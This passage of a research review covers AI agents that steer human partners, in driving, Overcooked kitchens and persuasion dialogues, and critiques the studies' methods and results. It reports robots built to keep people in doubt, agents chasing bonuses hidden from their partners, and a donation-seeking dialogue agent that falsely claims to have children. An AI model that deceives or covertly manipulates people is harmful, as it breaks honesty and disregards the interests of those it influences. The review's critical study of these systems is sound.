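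The driving study suggests that the kind of unpredictability matters. The car whose movements varied randomly lost its influence, and drivers found it easier to predict than the full model. Drivers can learn little from a small wobble in the steering about whether the car will eventually give way.

### What the doubt costs

Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that their robots "may mislead humans". The person is meant to remain unsure whether the machine is designed to avoid hitting them, even though the designers rewarded it for doing so. In a simulator, this makes people lose points and perhaps feel uneasy, but the drone study put them in a room with a real machine.

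Neither of the team's reports on these studies includes ratings of trust or comfort. Mun and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier studies, measured both with 30 drivers. Each driver met three versions of a merging car 20 times each. One was open about its intention and accommodating, one was always unpredictable, and the third switched between the two modes. It became unpredictable if fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded, or if it estimated that the driver expected it to yield. These are the median ratings on a seven-point scale:

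| | Open | Switching | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Feeling tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Trust that the car would behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Drivers took more and more advantage of the open car. The switching car used the controller described earlier, which influenced drivers as much as constant unpredictability did and earned more trust, so keeping drivers in constant doubt seems unnecessary. Even so, the switching car's median trust rating was two points below the open car's, and drivers felt significantly less comfortable with it.

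People may have preferred the open car partly because it tended to let them go first, and not only because it was predictable. A fairer comparison would use a car that makes clear it is going to merge and then does so. Mun and colleagues tested such a car only in simulation, where it held drivers back no better than the accommodating car. This result largely followed from how they had programmed the simulated drivers, who became cautious when uncertain and aggressive when they could predict the car. Nobody yet knows whether real drivers would yield to an assertive car that was completely open about its intentions.

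An example from Xie and colleagues suggests that an agent can also keep its influence by being reliable. They imagine an autonomous car that slows the traffic behind it before roadworks. If the car brakes for no visible reason, the driver behind will overtake it next time, but a driver whose trust it has already earned will slow down with it when it matters. The researchers did not test this with people.

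Reliability makes more sense for a teammate, because people who share a goal with a robot benefit from knowing what it will do. They may also have no reason to escape its influence. For example, the people who switched to the table robot's way kept to it when they repeated the task. If a robot has shown someone a better way of working, its influence can fade without loss because the person no longer needs it.

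Some newer work instead uses influence to reduce uncertainty. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) had a robot guide people towards situations where their next action would show what they were trying to do. In a shared cooking task, this let the robot work out the person's goal sooner and adapt its help accordingly.

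## An Overcooked agent trained on recordings of people

The air hockey robot learned to influence its opponent by playing many rounds against another robot, which is rarely possible when the partner is a person. In 2023, Hong and colleagues therefore trained an Overcooked agent entirely on recordings of people playing with each other. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without trying out actions during training.

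### Why simulated people were not enough

An agent could practise with simulated people, but designers have to decide how those people behave. Earlier research on influence mostly dealt with competitive games and driving, where designers can often assume that people choose nearly the best action available. The simulated car used this assumption to predict that drivers would brake. The assumption fails for a teammate who needs steering, because someone who already plays nearly as well as possible has little to gain from being steered. To simulate a person who plays badly, designers would need to know what mistakes real people make and how they react when a partner interferes, and they rarely know either.

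Practising with real people would solve that problem, but Hong and colleagues consider it potentially unsafe. In Overcooked, the worst outcome is a dull game, and the software can simulate the kitchen perfectly. The researchers chose not to rely on either advantage so that the method could also work in settings without them, such as a real kitchen.

Recordings show how people react to each other. If one player leaves an onion on the counter, the next few steps show whether the other player picks it up. An agent can build a steering strategy from recordings that never show anyone being steered successfully, as long as they contain the separate pieces of behaviour that the strategy combines.

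### Learning values without playing

The agent learns a number $Q(s,a)$ for each situation $s$ and action $a$. This is the total reward the team can expect if the agent takes that action and then plays as well as it can. Later rewards count for less, by 1% per time step in this study. After training, the agent always takes the action with the highest value.

Ordinary Q-learning adjusts $Q(s,a)$ towards a target:

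$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward at this step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the next situation. Because $s'$ includes what the partner did in the meantime, the values reflect people's reactions without a separate model of the person.

The maximum causes errors when the agent learns only from fixed recordings. Suppose that every recorded player who stood beside the pot with an onion dropped it in, and that the agent correctly values this at 10. Its neural network also guesses values for actions that nobody took at that point, say 12 for stepping left and 7 for standing still. The maximum selects the 12, which is too high, and training passes the error back to earlier situations. An agent that could play the game would step left, see the result and correct the value, but an agent that has only recordings can't test its guess.

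Hong and colleagues used a remedy from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It chooses the values that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-y\right)^2\right] + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where the averages run over the recorded situations and actions. Each term has its own job:

- The squared error keeps the values consistent with the recorded rewards and with what happened next.
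- The logarithm is close to the largest value among all the available actions, so minimising it lowers whichever action looks best.
- Subtracting $Q(s,a)$ raises the value of the action that the person actually took.
- The weight $\kappa$ sets how cautious the agent is.

In the onion example, the expression in the second pair of brackets equals 2.13. Lowering the guess of 12 by one point reduces it by 0.81, while lowering the guess of 7 by the same amount reduces it by only 0.004. The penalty therefore falls almost entirely on the value most likely to mislead the agent.

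Kumar and colleagues proved that if $\kappa$ is large enough, the estimated value of the agent's policy is very unlikely to exceed its true value. On several datasets of human behaviour, only their method, of those they tested, did better than imitating people.

But caution also works against steering. The penalty is the same quantity that an imitation agent minimises when it learns to predict people's actions. If $\kappa$ is very large, the penalty outweighs everything else and the agent copies what people did, including their bad habits. Effective steering is rare in recordings of ordinary play, so the agent needs enough freedom to choose actions that people seldom took.

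### Joining two recordings together

The agent can learn a strategy that nobody in the recordings carried out from start to finish. Researchers call this stitching. Suppose that in one recording, a player picks up a plate by mistake and leaves it on the counter, where nobody uses it. In another, a player picks up a plate that is already on the counter beside them, fills it with soup and delivers it. Both recordings include a plate lying near a player, so training can pass value from the delivery in the second back to leaving the plate on the counter in the first.

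The following example gives the team 40 points if the person delivers the soup. To keep the numbers simple, it discounts rewards by 10% per step and treats each stage as a single step. All values start at zero, and each pass through the recordings updates every value from those of the pass before:

| Stage | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person delivers the soup | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
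| The person fills the plate | 0 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| The person picks up the plate from the counter | 0 | 0 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| The agent puts the plate on the counter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29.2 |

The last row comes from one recording and the other three from another. After four passes, the agent values putting down the plate at 29.2, even though the player who did it earned nothing. If the agent filled the plate and delivered the soup itself, the team would earn 20 points one step later, which is worth 18. An imitation agent's only reason to prefer one action over the other would be that people usually deliver soup when they are holding a plate.

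This assumes that the person always takes the plate. If people in the recordings took it three times out of four, and the reward was zero when they ignored it, leaving it on the counter would be worth 21.9, and the agent would still do so. If they took it less than about 62% of the time, the agent would do better to deliver the soup itself. The values therefore reflect how readily people respond, like the table robot's estimate of adaptability, but they average over everyone in the recordings.

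Two recordings almost never contain the same situation, so Hong and colleagues described each moment with 64 numbers, including the agent's position relative to its partner and to the nearest plate, soup and pot. Moments with similar numbers get similar values. This makes stitching possible with little data, but it can also join moments that differ in important ways. For example, someone who left a plate on the counter for later is much more likely to pick it up than someone who finds it there unexpectedly. If the 64 numbers don't include who put the plate there, the agent may overestimate how well the trick works on a stranger.

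### Getting the person to deliver the soup

For their first experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games between people under the ordinary rules, each lasting 1,200 time steps. In another five games of the same length, they paid one player a small bonus for moving ingredients onto counters, without telling the other. The second player couldn't predict what their partner would do, so the pair made various mistakes. These games also supplied more examples of objects lying on counters, which this kind of steering relies on.

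The researchers then changed the agent's goal. In the kitchen called Asymmetric Advantages, a soup earned double if the human partner delivered it. In Forced Coordination, where a counter separates the cooks, a soup earned double if it contained only tomatoes. The agent was trained to earn these bonuses, but nobody told its human partners about them.

Ten people played with each of four agents, for a total of 30 games of 400 steps per agent and kitchen. The other three agents were:

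- one that imitated all the recordings;
- one that imitated only the 10 highest-scoring recordings;
- one that trained with a partner population, using the method of Strouse and colleagues.

The offline agent scored highest in the ordinary game and with either bonus. According to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, the agent averaged 220 points when human deliveries earned double, about 50% more than the next best agent. With the tomato bonus it averaged 165, about twice as much as the others.

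In one game with the delivery bonus, the agent put a plate on the counter near its partner and went to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The partner, who was carrying an onion, dropped it and used the plate to serve the soup. Hong and colleagues checked the recordings and found no example of this whole sequence, although players had sometimes picked up a plate by mistake and put it down on a counter. This is good evidence for stitching. The agent needed only 30,000 recorded time steps to learn it.

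The scores are a weaker measure of how much more soup the teams made, because soups counted double when the person delivered them. At 20 points for an ordinary soup, a rival team with about 147 points could have served seven soups delivered by the agent, or fewer than four delivered by the person. The offline agent's 220 points could have come from five or six soups, all delivered by the person. Some of its advantage may therefore reflect who delivered the soup rather than how well the team cooked. That is still a success under the stated objective, but only because the researchers chose this scoring rule.

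The imitation agents were also weak baselines once the bonuses applied. Pure imitation ignores reward, so it cannot pursue a new bonus, and imitating only the best recordings helps only if some of them happen to show the right behaviour. A stronger baseline would have been an agent that trained with a model of the people in the recordings, like one in the 2019 Overcooked study by Carroll and colleagues. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that an agent can learn steering from recordings, but not that offline learning is better than using the same recordings to build simulated partners for training.

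### Blocking the onions only when necessary

The agent can influence a person's next action by putting a plate in the right place. To change a longer-term plan, it needs to know which plan the person is following. In their other experiment, Hong and colleagues therefore gave the agent an estimate of its partner's latent strategy.

The study used two kitchens in which the cooks could get in each other's way, Counter Circuit and a more open version of Asymmetric Advantages. All-tomato soup again earned double, so a sensible agent would stand in front of the onions if its partner was going for them and otherwise do its own work.

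Suppose that blocking a partner loses the team 5 points because the agent does less of its own work, but gains the team 20 if the partner was about to fetch onions. If half of all partners are heading for the onions, an agent that always blocks gains 5 points on average, while one that can tell where its partner is going and blocks only when necessary gains 7.5. If only one partner in five is heading for the onions, always blocking loses 1 point on average, while selective blocking gains 3.

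The agent used an encoder to estimate the strategy, as LILI did with the air hockey striker. At every step, the encoder takes in the last four situations, $h$, and produces a probability distribution over eight numbers, $z$. A decoder then uses $z$ to predict which of the six actions the person will take, $a_H$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log d(a_H \mid z)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(f(z \mid h)\,\|\,p_0(z)\right)\right]$$

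where $f$ is the encoder and $d$ the decoder. The first part rewards accurate predictions. If someone has just taken two steps towards the onions, $z$ can help the decoder predict another step in that direction. The second part penalises the encoder for moving far from $p_0$, its estimate at the previous step, so that a single odd move doesn't completely change the estimate. The researchers then trained the agent with conservative Q-learning as before, except that each value now also depended on $z$.

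Unlike LILI, this agent updates its estimate during the game, so it can stop blocking once its partner turns towards the tomatoes. In the game that Hong and colleagues illustrate, it stopped blocking at that point and went back to its own task.

In each kitchen, the researchers recorded 20 training games of 1,200 steps. The player in the agent's role knew about the tomato bonus, while the other player was told only that they were missing some information. This encouraged the informed player to try different ways of influencing the other. Unlike the recordings for the plate experiment, these therefore contained deliberate attempts at steering, so the agent had less to work out on its own. The warning may also have made the recorded partners more receptive than usual, since a person who knows they are missing something is more likely to take a blocked path as a hint.

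The same 10 people tested the agents, again for 30 games of 400 steps each. Science News Explores reports that the full agent, which estimated its partner's strategy, scored roughly 50% more than the one without that estimate. Another agent received the recent history but had no separate training in predicting the partner. It did much better than an agent that saw only the present, but not as well as the full agent. It had the same information as the full agent, so learning to predict the person first seems to have made that information easier to use. The full agent also outscored an offline version of LILI.

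Hong and colleagues studied the two abilities separately. They don't know whether one agent could both invent a new way to steer and keep adjusting it as a person's strategy changes.

### Did the people change?

Hong and colleagues made two checks to see whether the higher scores came from changes in what people did.

For both agents, the reward was much higher in the last 100 steps of each game than in the first 100. The paper argues that the agent in the onion experiment changes its behaviour only when its partner does, so the improvement must have come from the person.

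However, part of the improvement may come from the way a game starts. The kitchen is empty at first, so the pair have to fill a pot and wait 20 steps for the soup to cook. If they deliver their first soup at step 45 and another every 25 steps after that, they will deliver three soups in the first 100 steps and four in the last 100, even though neither player has changed how they play.

People also get better with practice. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people playing Overcooked improved from game to game as they worked out shared strategies. When people played with an AI agent, scores stayed fairly constant, but the people tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to the agent. That tendency would earn a bonus for human delivery even without steering. It can't easily explain why the offline agent did better than the other agents, since people could have delivered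 more with those agents too. But it makes the change within a game harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues reported this change only for their own agents. If people had improved as much with the imitation agent, practice or the slow start would be the likelier cause.

Practice could also have carried over between games. If the 10 people shared the games equally, each played more than 50 across the two experiments. Anyone who could see the score had plenty of chances to notice that some soups were worth more.

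In the other check, the researchers paired each agent in the onion experiment with a simple program that always picked up onions, whatever the agent did. All the agents then scored about the same. The full agent's advantage therefore depended on having a partner who could respond, not just on better cooking. The result also suggests that failed attempts at steering did little to lower its score, since it did no worse than agents that never tried.

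This is the stronger of the two checks, but it doesn't fully separate steering from adapting. The full agent was trained to predict its partner's next move, which might help it stay out of a person's way or fetch the ingredient they were about to need. It has few chances to use this skill with a program that only goes for onions. The researchers could have tested for steering by counting how often people turned away from the onions with each agent, or how many soups contained only tomatoes.

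Such counts would not show whether people had adopted a new plan or had merely walked around an obstacle. Sagheb and colleagues mention a more direct test by Hsu and colleagues, which removes the robot and checks whether the person's behaviour changes. In this kitchen, a person who kept choosing tomatoes after the agent was removed would have learned a better way to play.

### What the players didn't know

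The study included only 10 people, too few to show much about how responses vary. Some people may ignore a plate left beside them or resist a partner that blocks their path. The researchers measured reward but didn't ask people whether they had noticed the agent's influence, minded it, or would want to play with it again.

The participants were also suboptimal in an unusual sense, because they were judged by a rule that the researchers had hidden from them. Telling them that tomato soup earned double might have worked better than blocking them, just as a spoken instruction got everyone to turn the table the robot's way. The agent couldn't speak, so the experiments show what implicit steering can do when words are unavailable, but not that it is better than an explanation.

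Hong and colleagues call influence "a double-edged sword". They say an agent can coach people who lack information it has, but if the agent is the one that lacks information, especially about what people value, it may steer them towards the wrong goal and leave them worse off. They give the example of recommender systems, which can waste people's time and contribute to polarisation by pursuing the wrong objective. They consider it crucial for future agents to account for their own uncertainty. The 2023 agent could not do this, and treated every trip to the onions as something to prevent.

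Micah Carroll, who helped create Overcooked-AI but was not involved in this study, told Science News Explores that blocking someone's path may be acceptable in a game, but that it could be dangerous for an AI system to block access to other places or to information. He said people don't yet have a good way to tell an AI which kinds of influence they accept, for example that it may argue for a strategy but not force them to follow it.

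### From kitchens to conversations

Hong and colleagues suggested dialogue as a more realistic test. The same mathematics applies to a conversation if the words so far are treated as the situation and the next reply as the action. Recorded conversations are easy to find, but few contain successful persuasion, and stitching needs at least some good segments to combine.

In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by using a language model to improve the recordings. They started with 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to give up to $2 to the charity Save the Children. The model read each finished conversation, picked out a weak reply and wrote a better one. Another model, trained on the original conversations, then simulated how the two people might have continued from there. This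 is easier than inventing a good strategy in advance, because the transcript already shows how the listener reacted. The team then trained an agent offline on the expanded dataset, which was five times the size of the original.

With 15 real users, the agent raised an average of $0.57 per conversation, compared with $0.52 for the next best. This is very weak evidence that it raises more, because individual donations varied by far more than 5 cents (the standard deviation for this agent was $0.75). With simulated donors, half of whom were unfriendly or sceptical, the averages were $0.85 and $0.64.

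Participants could keep whatever they didn't donate, so the agent gained when they gave up money. The agent influenced people, but they did not share a reward with it as teammates do. It also learned from the human recordings to make statements that only a human could honestly make. In one published example, it responds to a reluctant donor by claiming "I have children of my own".

*Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) left the language model unchanged and trained a small network to evaluate its strategies. The language model proposes a strategy and generates two good outcomes and two bad ones. The network, trained offline on earlier conversations, estimates how likely each outcome is, and the model can then revise its plan. In one example, the model's first plan was to tell a sceptical donor about the charity's achievements. The network estimated an 11% chance that the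 donor would become interested and a 58% chance that they would remain unconvinced, so the model changed its plan to offering evidence of how the charity spends its money.

Simulated donors gave this system an average of $0.87, compared with $0.78 for the next best method. The researchers also tested it in Avalon, a team game with hidden roles, which is closer to steering a teammate. The system played Merlin, who knows which players are on the opposing side and has to guide the loyal ones without revealing that he knows. It won 47% of games, compared with 42% for the best rival and 21% for the agent that had produced its training data. All the other players were programs too. The researchers warn that superhuman persuasion could do harm and that their method includes nothing to prevent it.

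Conversation also makes the problem of unseen actions much worse. An Overcooked player has six actions, but a speaker has a practically unlimited number of possible replies, and the recordings contain almost none of them. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) explains how a system can then overestimate the value of a poor reply and pass the error on to its other estimates. Its method avoids estimating long-term values and instead trains the system to predict good choices from what later happened in recorded conversations.

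Another solution is to give the agent fewer choices. In *DiPS*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which an operator tries to persuade a resident to leave home because of an approaching wildfire. Their system chooses among a small set of persuasion styles, each based on recordings of earlier conversations, and a language model writes the words. They trained the selector with implicit Q-learning, a later offline method that doesn't need to evaluate actions missing from the recordings. The selector received a reward of 1 if the resident agreed to leave and 0 otherwise. This goal fits steering better than persuading someone to donate does, because leaving is meant to benefit the resident.

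People playing the residents agreed to leave in 79% of conversations with this system, averaged across the characters, compared with 74% for a language model without recordings and 68% for one that could look up examples from all of them. The raw counts were 44, 42 and 35 out of 54 conversations. The system clearly did no worse than the model without recordings, but a difference of two conversations doesn't show that it did better. For the four characters that human operators had also dealt with in earlier research, the operators persuaded 89% and the three automated systems together persuaded 72%. The automated systems did worst when a resident needed something practical, such as a vehicle, because they made plausible promises without settling the arrangements.

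The same study supports the 2023 argument against relying on simulated people. In the first round of tests with simulated residents, the new system came last, with 63% agreeing to leave, compared with 81% for the plain language model. One character, an elderly woman with a dog, refused in all three of these conversations but agreed in seven out of eight when a person played her. After the researchers revised the simulated residents using what they had learned from people, the system came first with 92%. Because of those revisions, the simulation's match with the human results doesn't show that it would correctly predict how people respond to a different system.

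## Steering teams of two or three without human training data

Hong and colleagues had to record people playing in each kitchen before their agent could learn to steer. Collecting these recordings gets harder as teams grow, because each extra member adds new ways to divide the work. In May 2026, Sheng and Paleja proposed Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS), which trains an agent entirely in simulation, without human data, in teams of two or three. The agent then plays Overcooked with people it has never played with before.

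### Rewarding a useful set-up

Training has three stages. The first produces a pool of five simulated teams that play well in different ways. The teams learn by self-play, with the usual score plus a small reward for influence and another for actions that the other teams rarely take. The reward for rare actions stops all five teams from settling on the same convention.

To calculate the influence reward, the method first picks the action that would change the kitchen most, judging by where the cooks and objects are and who is holding what. It then estimates the probability that teammate $j$ will take this action within the next four steps. It does so twice, once from the situation alone ($\omega_j$) and once knowing what cook $i$ has just done ($q_{i\to j}$). In a team of $n$, cook $i$ earns the average increase:

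$$r_i^{\text{inf}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max\left(q_{i\to j}-\omega_j,\,0\right)$$

Suppose a cook in a team of three puts an onion on a counter. As a result, one teammate's probability of following up rises from 20% to 50%, and the other's falls from 10% to 8%. The decrease counts as zero, so the reward is the average, (0.30 + 0)/2 = 0.15. Real increases are usually closer to 0.001, so the researchers multiply them by five. Even then, they are tiny compared with the 20 points for delivering a soup, and they matter mainly early in training, when the teams hardly ever deliver one.

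The four-step window gives a teammate time to walk to the counter. Sheng and Paleja tested other lengths in Pipeline, a kitchen where cooks have to pass onions along a chain to get them to a pot. Teams of three cooks scored 32% more with a four-step window than with a one-step window, but they did worse with a seven-step window than with either of those. Over seven steps, a teammate may well take the action anyway, so the method gives credit for influence that never happened.

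A simpler method, rewarding the cooks for every handover, lowered scores. In three-player Pipeline, teams averaged 156 points with the influence reward, 105 with no extra reward and 48 with a handover bonus. Some teams passed items back and forth to collect the bonus. Biswas and colleagues, who counted how often one Overcooked player set up something the other used, avoided this by rewarding a handover only if the item ended up in a finished soup and never went back to the giver. Their agents learned to make more of these handovers, but their task scores stayed about the same.

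### Moving towards the better teams

The influence reward doesn't measure whether a teammate's follow-up is useful, so the other two stages use the team's score. In the second stage, a neural network learns to recognise the five teams from 20 steps of play. It takes each cook's position, direction, held object and action as input, and outputs the probability $p(m)$ that the play came from team $m$.

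In the third stage, a new agent trains with partners from the pool. Each team has a quality rating $S(m)$ between 0 and 1, based on how well it scores. The quality of the current play is the average of these ratings, weighted by how much the play resembles each team:

$$Q = \sum_m p(m)\,S(m)$$

With a pool of three teams, the calculation might look like this:

| | Quality rating | Resemblance now | Resemblance 10 steps later |
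|---|---|---|---|
| Weak team | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Middling team | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Strong team | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Quality of play, Q | | 0.38 | 0.68 |

The agent earns a steering bonus of half the increase in quality over 10 steps, here 0.15. It can earn this at each of the 10 steps before a sudden improvement, for a total of 1.5 points. Sheng and Paleja set no penalty for a fall in quality because they didn't want to punish every brief lapse. In principle, the agent could play badly and then recover to earn the bonus again, but it would probably lose more than 1.5 points from soup.

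The bonus is the same whether the agent or its partners improve. The network's input includes the agent's behavior as well as its partners', so the agent can raise $Q$ just by playing its own part as the strong team would. The partners are also frozen during this stage, so the agent gets no practice at changing a partner's habits. The training therefore doesn't guarantee everything the method's name suggests.

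Finally, the researchers train one agent for each position in the team and have a single network copy them all. This network plays with people, and it still receives a summary of the team's recent play but no longer calculates the bonus.

### Ten people alone and ten pairs

Sheng and Paleja tested the agent with 30 people. Ten played one-on-one with it, and the other 20 played in pairs, forming teams of three with the agent. Everyone also played with two other agents that had trained with varied partners but without a steering bonus. MEP trained with a population of partners that was rewarded for being varied, while GAMMA used a generative model to create more partners.

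Each person or pair played in three kitchens with each agent. The order of the agents was random, but the kitchens always came in the same order. Talking was forbidden. The steering agent scored significantly higher in one kitchen for each team size:

| Team | Kitchen | Steering agent | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person and an agent | Pipeline | 251.4 | 217.0 (p = 0.039) | 173.7 (p = 0.0039) |
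| Two people and an agent | Forced Coordination | 479.1 | 435.1 (p = 0.035) | 423.0 (p = 0.035) |

The other eight comparisons were not significant, though with only 10 teams of each size, the study could easily have missed real differences. Making 12 comparisons also raised the chance of a false positive, and Sheng and Paleja corrected only for the two in each kitchen. If they had corrected for all 12, only the win over GAMMA in Pipeline would have remained significant. That result is solid. Its corrected p-value, 0.0039, is the lowest possible with 10 people on a standard two-sided test, so all 10 must have scored higher with the steering agent.

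A finished soup is worth 34 points in this version of the game, because the team also earns small amounts for adding onions and picking up the soup. The significant gains therefore equal one to just over two extra soups per game.

The researchers had also tested the agents with partners simulated by GPT-5-mini, a language model they instructed to be agreeable, extraverted or neurotic. In two-player Pipeline, the steering agent beat MEP by 107% with these partners but by only 16% with people. This gap is another reason to be wary of results from simulated people.

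After playing with each agent, participants rated it for trust, fluency, satisfaction and how fairly the work was shared. Those in pairs also rated each other. The steering agent's ratings were generally good compared with the other agents', but people trusted all the agents less than they trusted their human teammate. Sheng and Paleja conclude that better performance isn't enough to close this gap. Part of the gap may come from the setting, since nearly all the pairs were in the same room and could read each other's body language. The researchers also warn that an agent like this could disrupt coordination between the people.

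### When a simple rule wins

In the three-player Pipeline kitchen, no learned agent matched a rule the researchers wrote by hand, which gives each cook a fixed job and has them pass items along the line. Two standard methods for training teams scored 68% and 63% less than the rule. Given their average scores, the rule must have earned about 328 points. With simulated partners, the steering agent averaged 148.3 points, less than half as much.

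An earlier paper by Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024), *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, found a similar gap. Its kitchen task awarded 50 points for soup with mixed ingredients and 30 for plain soup, but cooks had to pass ingredients across a counter to make mixed soup. Two programs that followed a simple sharing rule scored 408, while two that worked separately scored 306. A neural network trained with a population of partners scored only 295 with its simulated partner.

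The researchers suggest that the network learned to do everything itself because about a third of the population's members were untrained and moved at random. They also tested five kinds of agent, including this network, with 50 people, and none of the groups came near 408 in this kitchen.

But the sharing rule scored 408 with a partner that also followed it. If a person didn't understand what the ingredients on the counter were for, the program might do no better than the learned agents. The rule shows how much a team can gain from a better convention, but an agent would still have to steer a person into adopting it.

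The same study also tested the reverse of steering by letting one group of people edit their agent's decision rules between games. Their scores improved significantly over four games, and their best scores were higher than those of people whose agent had the same starting rules but couldn't be edited. Their best scores did not differ significantly from those of people who played with the neural network, even though the editable agent started out much weaker, with 171 points in simulation. With 10 people in each group, this doesn't show that the two were equally good, but it suggests that if someone has a better plan than the agent, a way to tell the agent may help more than further training.

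### Better cooking or better partners

Sheng and Paleja measured the team's score but didn't report whether people played differently with the steering agent. One questionnaire item asked about having to adjust to the AI teammate, but the published ratings combine it with other items.

The agent may simply have been a better cook. In two-player Pipeline, it beat MEP by 16.5% when both played with simulated partners that had finished learning, and by 16% when they played with people, so the gain was about the same whether or not the partner could learn. In contrast, Hong and colleagues' steering agent lost its advantage when they paired it with a program that always fetched onions. The simulated partners in Pipeline were more responsive than that program, so the agent may still have influenced what they did from moment to moment. Even so, the results can be explained without assuming that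 people changed their habits.

Better training could also explain the gain. In Pipeline, a team earns nothing until it has completed a long chain of actions, so agents trained in the ordinary way rarely discover good play. The influence reward helped the simulated teams overcome this problem, and an agent that practises with better teams will probably learn to cook better. The researchers tested the influence reward separately, but they didn't test an agent without the steering bonus.

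The most useful control would be an agent with the same pool of partners, team-recognition network and amount of training, but no steering bonus. If people scored as well with this agent as with the steering agent, the bonus would be unnecessary. The researchers could also count how often people picked up what each agent left for them. Finally, they could have everyone play a last game with the same neutral partner. If people who had played with the steering agent then passed more onions than the others, they would have learned something from it.

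The score isn't enough to determine this, because people can change how they play without affecting it. In the *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* games described earlier, for example, people took over more of the deliveries while their teams' scores stayed about the same.

The score reflects cooperation better in some kitchens than in others. In Biswas and colleagues' study with people, it correlated strongly with useful handovers when a barrier forced the players to cooperate (r = 0.81) but only weakly when cooperation was optional (r = 0.19). The people in that study also tried to steer the agents. In the optional kitchen, they often put down an item that their partner could have used, but the agents ignored between 70% and 98% of these offers. MEP, one of the rival agents in Sheng and Paleja's study, ignored 82%. An agent could therefore outscore MEP by accepting help more often, without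 changing the person's behavior.

### TALENTS, which adapts

The comparison also leaves out TALENTS, a strong alternative to steering. This agent, described earlier, sorts partners into types and plays the best reply to each type. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), Li, Shi and colleagues tested it with 119 people, who each played one four-minute game with TALENTS, one with GAMMA and one with an agent that had learned a single best reply to a whole partner population. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both, F(2, 166) = 5.76, p = 0.003. People also trusted TALENTS more than the single-reply agent and found it more fluent to work with, but its ratings were not significantly better than GAMMA's.

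Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that TALENTS is a closer rival than the agents they chose. They excluded it because it selects ready-made actions, such as fetching an ingredient, whereas their agents choose every step. The decision was reasonable, since ready-made actions would have given TALENTS extra knowledge of the task, but it means that nobody has compared this kind of steering with the best available adaptation. Agents can beat the rivals in the study by adapting alone. TALENTS outscored GAMMA, and Zhang and colleagues' agent outscored MEP in two kitchens it had not trained in.

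Steering and adapting may also suit different kitchens. In simulation, TALENTS did best in three of the four kitchens but did worse than the single-reply agent in Forced Coordination, where a barrier keeps either cook from making soup alone. Li and colleagues think this is because many of TALENTS's training partners were poor cooks. If a partner behind a barrier never passes an onion, the agent gets no reward and learns little. The influence reward was designed for this situation, since it credits a promising set-up before any soup exists, and Sheng and Paleja's pairs gained most clearly in Forced Coordination.

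*From Following to Leading* (2026), a later thesis by TALENTS first author Li, examines how an agent that models how its teammate learns could guide that teammate towards better conventions. This comes closer to changing a partner's habits than training with frozen partners does.

### The effect of playing speed

An agent's speed can also affect the score and what people do. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, had people play 20 games of Overcooked with an agent trained by self-play. The agent acted at every frame for 91 people, while for another 85 it waited between actions for as long as a person typically would.

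The researchers divided the average number of soups made by mixed teams by the average for pairs of people or pairs of agents, whichever was higher. The result was 0.13 with the fast agent and 0.75 with the slow one. Mixed teams did far worse than pairs of people with the fast agent and came much closer to them with the slow one. However, part of the increase in the ratio came from a lower baseline, because slowing the agents also removed the advantage that pairs of agents had over pairs of people.

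People's roles changed too. With the fast agent, people did more of every job the researchers counted than the agent did. When the agent slowed down, it concentrated on adding onions and left more of the plating to the person. The agent followed the same policy at both speeds, so a change in people's roles and better team performance are not enough to show that an agent steered its partner. The agent had probably struggled at full speed because it had trained only with partners as fast as itself.

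Speed can't explain the steering agent's results, because the game moved on only when everyone had chosen an action. This rule, which Paleja and colleagues also used in 2024, gave people time to think, so the results may not carry over to a kitchen game played in real time. Li and colleagues kept the game running in real time and slowed their agents instead, because people manage only three or four actions in the time an agent takes ten. They suspect the slowdown made it harder for their agents to plan ahead.

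## A robot that acts to find out what its partner wants

In the games where all-tomato soup paid double, Hong and colleagues treated a cook who kept fetching onions as a poor player to steer. The cook may not have known about the bonus, or may have fetched onions out of habit. But the cook may also have wanted onion soup, and so have been playing badly only by the designers' standard. In all three cases, the cook would keep fetching onions.

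An agent that only watches can't tell whether the cook doesn't know about the bonus or has a different goal. Suppose it starts by giving the first explanation a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. The cook will go to the onions on every trip in either case, so Bayes' rule leaves both probabilities unchanged no matter how many trips the agent watches.

The agent learns something only if the situation changes in a way that affects one kind of cook more than the other. Say that someone tells the cook about the bonus. Of the cooks who hadn't known, 90% would switch to tomatoes, but only 10% of those with a different goal would. If this cook stays with onions, then

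$$P(\text{different goal} \mid \text{stays}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.79$$

If the cook switches, the probability that they simply hadn't known rises to 0.95.

Telling the cook is also enough to move most uninformed cooks to tomatoes. Suppose that moving an uninformed cook to tomatoes is worth 10 points, while making someone give up the soup they want does 20 points of harm. Steering everyone gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average. Telling everyone and then leaving alone those who stay with onions gains 5.7 points.

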